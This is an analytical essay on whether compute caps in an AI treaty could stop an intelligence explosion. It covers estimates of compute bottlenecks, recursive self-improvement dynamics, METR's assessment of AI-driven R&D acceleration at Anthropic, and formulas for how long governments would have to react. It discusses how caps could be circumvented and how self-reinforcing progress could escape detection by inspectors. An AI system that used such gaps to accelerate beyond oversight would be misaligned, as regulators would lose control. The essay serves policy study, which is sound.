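Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per researcher, the two inputs probably substitute well for each other.

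On that measure, σ was 2.58, so labour could replace compute easily. But frontier models had grown enormously over the same years, and a meaningful test of a new method may need to be nearly as large as the model it is meant for. So Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, in which the input was the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, even though each computing operation had become cheaper. The result was a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers were useless without extra experiments.

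The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ/β be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour's weight reduces the returns, so with an α of 0.5, λ/β would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

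Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and pieced together some of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute, which is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two sources may define training differently. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

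### Can better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Those who think an explosion is possible reply that K would effectively grow. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for training, so a company can test more ideas on the same chips. If doubling S also doubles the number of useful experiments, labour and experiments grow together. R then rises in proportion to S, the limits in the table disappear, and the outcome depends on λ/β again.

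Whitfill and Wu's second estimate accounts for this. Suppose a company has enough research compute for three experiments the size of its largest model, and then discovers a method that is twice as efficient. It can now train its old model with half the compute, but it will probably use the other half to train a better model. An experiment the size of the new model takes as many operations as before, so the company can still run only three.

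So the reply works for experiments that can stay at a fixed level of capability, but not for those that have to keep up with the frontier. Testing a faster way to run an existing model is clearly of the first kind, since engineers don't have to train a new one. A new design for a model's network is more likely to need a large test. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running models more efficiently, and less with new designs.

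### Too many researchers for the work

Even with plenty of chips, a company might be unable to use all its AI researchers at once. The standard model allows for some waste through λ but sets no upper limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would always make progress a thousand times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. He writes that no number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, then make them, then test them.

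Trammell sees two constraints on the speed of AI research. The first is that some steps in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. The second is that researchers have to divide the work sensibly, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model may share code well but have trouble thinking differently from each other. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

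The outcome then depends on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing up research. If their tools for doing so improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If the tools improve more slowly, an explosion may still happen but take longer. If they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate only once. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually, and says researchers have barely studied these limits. One test he proposes is to give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and see when the extra agents stop helping.

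*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) claims that the insights behind new kinds of AI have to come in sequence, and that running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't help to produce them. Faster thinking would help, however. An AI researcher that thought a hundred times faster than a person could do a year of such work in less than four days. But a month-long experiment would still take a month, so the researcher would soon be waiting for results.

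The time between generations matters for a similar reason. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI labour can become infinite in a finite time only if generations shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit in that time. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. If no generation can take less than six months, only four fit. A treaty can still fail within four generations, or even two, if each brings a large enough gain.

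### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency improves with more research, how much AI capability improves with more efficiency, and how much research increases with more capability. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

For the first, they use a value of 1 because they assume that efficiency and research input have both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They calculate from this that each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so research would have to be at least 15% more productive with Opus 4.8 than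 with Opus 4.7.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of a model from early 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Even if Anthropic's engineers were right to say in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, the gain would be only about 9% per point. To sustain itself, the loop would have needed a gain of more than ninefold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

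That conclusion depends on which efficiency estimate is used. The paper's own list of estimates includes Epoch AI's tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The true gain could still be below the threshold if the productivity figure is inflated. The calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers companies should publish than for determining which side of the threshold they are on.

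Acceleration might also be brief. If AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, overall efficiency can at most double. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* suggests that AI agents take the easiest improvements first. In an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the changes that worked were mostly small adjustments to settings, and included a different random starting point.

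Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is more likely to be in narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, than in everything AI does. An AI that excelled at making training more efficient might not become much better at diplomacy or scientific judgement. That would help an endpoint cap, since narrow skills alone would not amount to superintelligence. But a narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn new subjects from very little data, and its progress would then spread to other skills.

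### Progress that feeds on itself before anyone notices

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop rather like an epidemic. He defines a reproduction number that compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder the next improvement becomes to find. The benefits of each improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1.

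In his basic model, extra compute or staff speeds up progress without changing this number. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop is self-reinforcing, and a loop that has just become self-reinforcing can look like ordinary growth. This is a problem for governments that plan to act once they see an explosion starting. The number can also pass 1 well before AI reaches human level, so a capability limit wouldn't reliably mark the danger point.

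Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios whose main settings he assumed. Without feedback, superintelligence arrives after 96 years. In one scenario, the number rises slightly above 1 and drops below it again well before AI reaches human level, yet superintelligence arrives after 25 years. In another, the number never reaches 1, and superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. The scenarios show why a cap could fail without a sustained explosion, though their figures are not forecasts.

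He also finds that several companies can form a self-reinforcing network by using each other's improvements, even when none of them has a number above 1 by itself. An inspector who checked one company at a time could miss this.

The model also gives some support to process rules. When research is very fast, self-reinforcing progress is limited mainly by how long an improvement takes to reach a working successor and start helping with research. With a reproduction number of 2, the benefit at best doubles about once per cycle, however many researchers there are. A waiting period that lengthened the cycle from six months to nine would lengthen the doubling time by the same proportion.

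Burtsev claims that compute doesn't affect the strength of the self-improvement loop, which seems to contradict the case for an experiment bottleneck. But he recognises that a shortage of experiments can weaken the loop by keeping good ideas out of the next model. His claim therefore holds only while companies have enough compute to test and use what their AI researchers find.

### What a limit on single runs leaves free

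All these arguments about bottlenecks depend on total compute staying fixed. A limit on the size of a training run doesn't keep it fixed, because a company can obey the limit and still buy more chips to run more experiments or more artificial researchers.

A company with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is enough for one training run at Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP, or about 1,300 runs at the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and MIRI chose. If experiments of 10^21 FLOP were informative, the company could run more than a million of them in a year.

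| Rule | Size of one training run | Number of experiments | Number of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each training run | Limited | Free to grow | Free to grow |
| Limit on total chips | Limited by the total | Limited by chips and efficiency | Limited by chips and efficiency |
| Both | Limited | Limited by chips and efficiency | Limited by chips and efficiency |

A limit on single runs can remove the bottleneck that sceptics rely on. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which weighs most heavily against an explosion, is therefore the least reassuring about this kind of cap. In that estimate, experiments are scarce because frontier models keep getting bigger, and the cap would stop that growth. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, companies could run 3.3 times as many full-size experiments each year as the year before, and 36 times as many after three years.

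A low cap would also shorten the time between generations. Training the largest models now takes months, but ten thousand H100s at 40% of their peak speed could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Testing and planning would take longer than that, so training would no longer be the slowest step.

The number of artificial researchers would keep growing too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software together cut the compute cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. A company that spent the same amount every year could run 64 times as many copies after three years. It would probably spend more, because it could buy chips with the money it earned from permitted AI. Aguirre's limit on running AI would restrict each system but not the number of systems.

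Compute would stay fixed, as the sceptics assume, only if governments controlled the total number of chips. Even then, a company could move chips from serving customers to research. If research started with a third of the chips, moving the rest would triple its compute once, so a strict rule would also have to limit research's share. MIRI's treaty would make such a rule possible by putting chips in monitored sites. But it requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the company in the example could do more than 100,000 of those a year. The treaty's research bans, and the inspectors who enforce them, would have to stop any banned research that the compute limits did not prevent.

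Under a freeze on chips, whether an explosion happens would depend on the disputed numbers. Tadepalli's simulations suggest roughly even odds of an explosion if experiments don't hold research back, and much lower odds if they do. Reducing the number of chips would be more reliable. Halving the chips would halve the compute for experiments, which halves research input if experiments are the bottleneck and AI labour is plentiful. If experiments are not the bottleneck, it would still halve the number of artificial researchers the company can run.

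### From small experiments to large models

How much a company could learn from a million small experiments depends on whether the results hold for bigger models. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier on the number of useful experiments that a given amount of compute allows. If researchers can predict a frontier model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size, the multiplier is a thousand. A constant multiplier doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens, because it raises the starting level and not the rate of growth. But AI that kept getting better at these predictions would raise the multiplier over time and ease the compute bottleneck.

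There is evidence that some methods work much better in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others finding that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A thousandfold gain would take seven and a half years at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Suppose training compute is 100 units. Raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect unless training compute also increases. If AI worked like this, a limit on the compute used in a single training run would cap capability, however many automated researchers were improving the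 algorithms. This case is the best argument that premise 3 is false.

The real relationship is probably less extreme. The figures from Gundlach and others don't cover reinforcement learning, which matters a great deal for research skills. Companies have published little about how its results change with scale. The figures also come from a period when the leading companies were trying to improve their largest models. Under a cap, everyone would be looking for methods that worked at the permitted size and could test them at that size without extrapolating, so progress there might be much faster than it has been.

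Methods that work only above the cap would create a different danger. Researchers could develop them in small experiments without knowing how well they would work at scale, and the permitted models would show little sign of improvement. The longer the cap lasted, the more of these methods would accumulate, and the more a government or company could gain from a single illegal run.

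## How much AI speeds up AI research now

No company has yet built a superintelligence, so an endpoint cap would permit every AI system that exists today. If those systems could already do most AI research, premise 1 of the objection would be true on the day the cap took effect. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from people working with AI, and much less from AI working alone.

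### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

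The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used to test whether the research loop sustains itself. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that they now rise 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

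METR could include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. These models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could reach that conclusion. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

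The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 may be lower because the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration in the main estimate. Another possibility it gives is that other developers tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading. Given these uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3.

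The 80% is less well supported than the 1.9. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious cause other than AI. But other causes are still possible, and METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed this year without AI, so METR had to judge that from interviews, surveys and internal evidence that it found hard to interpret.

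Outsiders can't check that judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". METR admits that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal, and its own team did not fully agree about what the evidence meant.

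METR's researchers changed their minds, which is some reason to trust them here, since people are easier to mislead when they are looking for an effect they already believe in. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

METR also looked for anything that might soon halt the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. The economists' debate over whether experiments will hold back automated research is therefore still largely unresolved, though the people with the best view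 of one company's data haven't yet seen this happen.

### Twofold, or just under

Anthropic's public position in September was that AI had not yet produced a sustained twofold acceleration. METR's headline figure covers acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic was considering only AI's contribution. On METR's central figures, the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI by itself raised the pace about 1.7-fold, and Anthropic's statement would be correct.

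METR's estimate also extends later, to the end of October, and includes models that Anthropic finished training after its August risk report. If AI's contribution is growing, a later estimate should be higher.

Anthropic's public wording made the speedup from AI look more clearly below a factor of 2 than it was. In its August report, the company publicly said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

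The difference matters because companies attach rules to such numbers. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR has since written that Anthropic appears to have crossed the policy's line for "dramatic acceleration". A treaty that relied on a similar threshold would face the same dispute with much more at stake, and the party being measured would hold most of the data.

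A compute cap leaves software progress free, so the relevant number is how much software progress alone has sped up, which neither version of the number quite measures. Since compute did not grow faster than before, better methods and data must have supplied nearly all of the extra speed. The DeepMind researchers' breakdown implies that algorithms used to supply about 45% of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, and hardware and investment the other 55%. If the hardware and investment part stayed the same while the total rose from 1 to 1.9, the algorithmic part rose threefold, from 0.45 to 1.35. Epoch AI's higher estimate of past algorithmic progress gives a 2.4-fold rise. These breakdowns describe the whole industry, so they fit Anthropic only roughly, but they suggest that software progress has accelerated by more than METR's headline figure.

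### Why the share of code is a poor guide

The best-known figure from inside a laboratory is Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how fast anyone is working. If engineers wrote one line fewer for every line Claude wrote, the company would produce the same amount of code as before.

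In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

Another reason eight times the code is not eight times the research is that coding takes up only part of a researcher's time. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and the other half on work such as planning experiments and reading the results. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, she finishes projects only twice as fast and writes only twice as much code. Even instantaneous coding would produce an eightfold rise in this way only if coding had taken up seven-eighths of her time.

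So either people now use more code for each piece of research, or they have found ways to substitute code for other work. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much this could increase research output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that each line of code was as useful and as concise as before. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, and when code takes almost no effort to write, people probably write a lot that they wouldn't have bothered with before. In a discussion of Kwa's note on LessWrong, one reader argued that easier coding lets people test more ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before.

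Some of the additional code is clearly useful. Anthropic says that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. But the company would otherwise have left it undone, so counting it as four years of saved labour would exaggerate how much sooner the next model will arrive.

### Asking the staff

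Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps them, and the answers have grown quickly.

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | about 4× (median) |
| A few months before October 2026 | Anthropic staff | Productivity with Mythos 5 | about 6× |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in Slack polls | Productivity with the best internal model | about 12× |

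If these figures described the company as a whole, METR would have found much more than a doubling. It called the October polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one employee's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An engineer who works twelve times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for a colleague to review the result.

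A survey that METR (2026) published in May suggests how much the wording of the question matters. Respondents said that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Someone who finishes three reports in the time of one has not tripled the value of her work if only the first was important. When asked the same question about three dates, respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even these answers are too high.

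Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but objected to the survey because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a no. Staff opinion is too unreliable to support a treaty threshold, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

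### What AI can do without help

A company could double its research pace with AI assistants that never choose an experiment, so a speedup doesn't show that AI can do research independently. The objection that a cap would come too late depends on systems that can take over most of the work, including choosing at least some of the experiments.

AI is strongest where people have already set the goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test is useful but narrow, because the computer can time every attempt and it is always clear which version is better.

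In a more open-ended test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, as it would need to for a company trying to build a better frontier model.

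Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic selected moments when people had gone wrong, the researchers' choices were easier to beat than usual. The improvement between models is more informative than the scores themselves, though the judge was also a Claude model and might favour the same kinds of suggestions as the models it judged.

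The same problem affects the company's broadest estimate. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That would make premise 1 true within about a year. However, the growth so far may have come from the parts of the job that were easiest to hand over, and it may slow when only the hard parts remain.

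OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September. By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher therefore has to keep watching in case the agent needs help, even on tasks that OpenAI counts as successes. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even as its models improved elsewhere. OpenAI's next target is a full automated researcher by March 2028, which implies that the company thinks the intern is well short of one.

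The best outside test of whether AI can complete a research project is very small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

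Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, and the authors may have judged the work strictly because they had answered the same questions themselves. Anthropic has also trained at least three stronger models since. But this test comes closest to what premise 1 requires, because the questions were open, the agents couldn't copy the answers, and experts in the field judged the quality of the work. Laboratories most often measure the part of the work that the agents passed and seldom measure the part they failed.

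This fits Salvaggio's argument that recent gains come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's index is also biased toward such tasks, which METR lists among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, and not to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Choosing a research direction is a very messy task in this sense.

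Anthropic replies that AI research needs less inspiration than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. If that is right, AI could automate most of the research without good research taste, and a few people could direct an enormous amount of it. The Kirgis result counts against this a little, because the agents were given their questions and still produced work that experts wouldn't accept.

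### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about where the automation of AI research was leading. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

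Most of the researchers expected AI to speed up coding first, then take over parts of research while people set the overall direction, and finally run the whole cycle by itself. One company scientist said that a model that is very good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of both.

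The interviewees disagreed about how hard the last stage would be. People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, and compute was the constraint mentioned most often. The company scientists had seen more of the recent progress, but their employers also had a reason to impress investors. Some academics admitted that talking about an intelligence explosion could make a person look like a crank in academia.

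Field and colleagues also report in their summary that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves as AI became more useful for research. Their detailed results show less agreement. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected this and a fifth expected public release. METR's dependence on three unreleased models suggests that the 17 were right, at least for a few months at a time.

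These numbers support only limited conclusions. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and six in seven did not take part. They recruited partly through personal contacts and through papers on self-improvement, which probably produced a group unusually interested in the subject. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude did some of the sorting. The interviews show what informed people expected in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR found the acceleration, and some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

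### How far AI is from doing most of the research

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at one leading company and running many of its experiments, but people still chose most of the problems and decided which results to believe. This falls somewhere in the second stage described by Field and colleagues' interviewees.

The speed-up in research gives another rough measure of how much of the work AI does. If AI did its share instantly, doubling the pace would mean that AI was doing half of the work that used to hold research up, and tripling it would mean two-thirds. The real share would have to be higher for any given speed-up, because AI takes time and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. On this measure, the best internal systems may already do about half of the work, counted in hours that people would have needed. They would be far from premise 1, though, if people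 still make every decision that the rest of the work depends on.

Those systems could cause problems for a cap without fully meeting premise 1. With the software progress inferred from METR's figures, covering a given margin would already take only a third to two-fifths as long as it did before. MIRI's researchers thought states would have to control inference once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, and it is now hard to argue that half, or even a quarter, is not substantial.

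The most direct way to improve these measurements would be a larger version of the Kirgis test, with dozens of unpublished problems and expert judges who did not know whether a person or an AI had done the work. Repeating it on each new model, including unreleased ones, would show whether AI was getting better at research judgement or only at engineering. Companies could also report how many hours of human attention each successful project required. If that number fell towards zero while experts still accepted the results, premise 1 would be coming true, whatever share of the code AI had written.

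Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires a comparison with research done without it. METR (2026) writes that timing people on individual tasks no longer measures the effect well, and suggests alternatives such as studying transcripts of agents' work. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model on capability research, so evaluators could also estimate what the model adds by recording how much the same teams get done just before and just after the wait ends. Two weeks is short for this, and a wait of two or three months would give a much clearer answer.

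Little of this would help if companies kept the results to themselves. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks of METR's report, but a company's account of itself can't replace the evidence it redacted. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary. A government considering a cap would need at least that much from every frontier company. METR has published such an assessment for only one of them, at that company's invitation.

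## How much time would be left to react

Even a government that could see all of a company's data would need time to act on it. Premise 4 of the objection is that AI could get from the cap to superintelligence before anyone detected the change and responded. A rough formula shows what determines how long AI would take to get there.

Let g be the factor by which better methods normally raise software efficiency in a year, s the factor by which AI speeds up research, and M the margin between the cap and superintelligence. If training compute stays fixed, effective compute grows by a factor of g^(s × t) in t years. It has covered the margin when

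t = ln M / (s × ln g)

The table gives the result in months. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows where the line to superintelligence lies, so M is unknown.

| Margin M | Yearly gain g | Ordinary pace (s = 1) | Twice the pace (s = 2) | Ten times the pace (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 25 months | 13 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 | 6 | 15 months | 8 months | 1.5 months |
| 1,000 | 3 | 75 months | 38 months | 7.5 months |
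| 1,000 | 6 | 46 months | 23 months | 4.6 months |

Doubling s halves the time left to react, while doubling g from 3 to 6 cuts it by less than 40%. Making the margin a hundred times larger only triples the time. The formula holds s constant, so it overestimates the time if each improvement speeds up the next and underestimates it if a shortage of experiments slows research.

### How fast methods improve

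Genewein and colleagues report estimates of g between 3 and 6. The lower figure comes partly from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, has fallen about threefold a year. The higher figure comes from a 2025 study by Ho and others that combined results from many benchmarks. A broad measure suits a superintelligence cap better than an image test does, because the cap concerns general ability.

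*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also uses the higher figure, a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, or 6.3-fold a year. The figure comes from the same study by Ho and others, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's range for g, from 2 to 50, is much wider. With a margin of 10 and research at twice its ordinary pace, the time left to react would be 20 months if g is 2 and three and a half months if g is 50. Legislators can't plan around a number this uncertain and would be wise to assume a value near the fast end of the range.

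Some published figures are higher still, but they measure the price of running a finished model. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year on average, and Chan and colleagues cite falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall, and competition between sellers may too. These figures don't show how quickly a training run of fixed size gets better, but they do suggest how fast a company could multiply its artificial researchers, which would raise s.

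### Close to the line or far below it

An endpoint cap leaves a small margin because it permits nearly everything short of superintelligence, while an early cap leaves a large one. If the margins were factors of 10 and 1,000, the early cap would leave three times as long to react at any given pace of research.

The bigger difference is in the pace of research. Systems just below an endpoint cap might be able to do most AI research, so s could be 10 or more. An early cap aims to stop AI before that stage, which would keep s near its present value. If g is 3 and AI roughly doubles the pace of research today, the endpoint cap's 2.5 months should therefore be compared with the early cap's 38. If the early cap came too late to stop AI from speeding up research tenfold, its 38 months would shrink to 7.5.

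A cap defined by capability and set at superintelligence itself leaves no margin. M is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the time between the first violation and the disaster is zero too. Such a cap needs alarms below the limit, and the time left to react then depends on the margin between the last alarm and superintelligence.

### What a wait between models would add

If there are six more generations, as Häggström assumes, and no other progress during the waits, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These additions look large next to the shortest times in the table. With g at 3, a margin of 10 and research at ten times its ordinary pace, the time would rise from 2.5 months to about 5 with 14-day waits, 14 with 60-day waits and 20 with 90-day waits.

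The result depends on the number of generations being six, which Häggström warns may be a gross overestimate. Covering a margin of 10 in six steps would require each model to improve on the last by a factor of only about 1.5. If companies covered it in two larger steps, the 90-day wait would add six months and the 14-day wait four weeks. Having to wait after every model would also give a company a reason to train fewer models, each a bigger advance, which would leave less warning between them.

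The most extreme case in Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is growth that becomes infinite by a finite date. This requires ever-shorter generations, so any fixed wait rules it out for companies that obey it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite by a finite date. A fixed wait doesn't by itself rule out this kind of growth, which could still be far too fast for a treaty.

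### Forecasts of the takeoff

Chan and colleagues give the most transparent calculation. Their 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They start from the moment when AI has fully automated AI research and assume that the first doubling of software quality then takes 4.5 months, as it does now. From historical data, they estimate that each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The total time is

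4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

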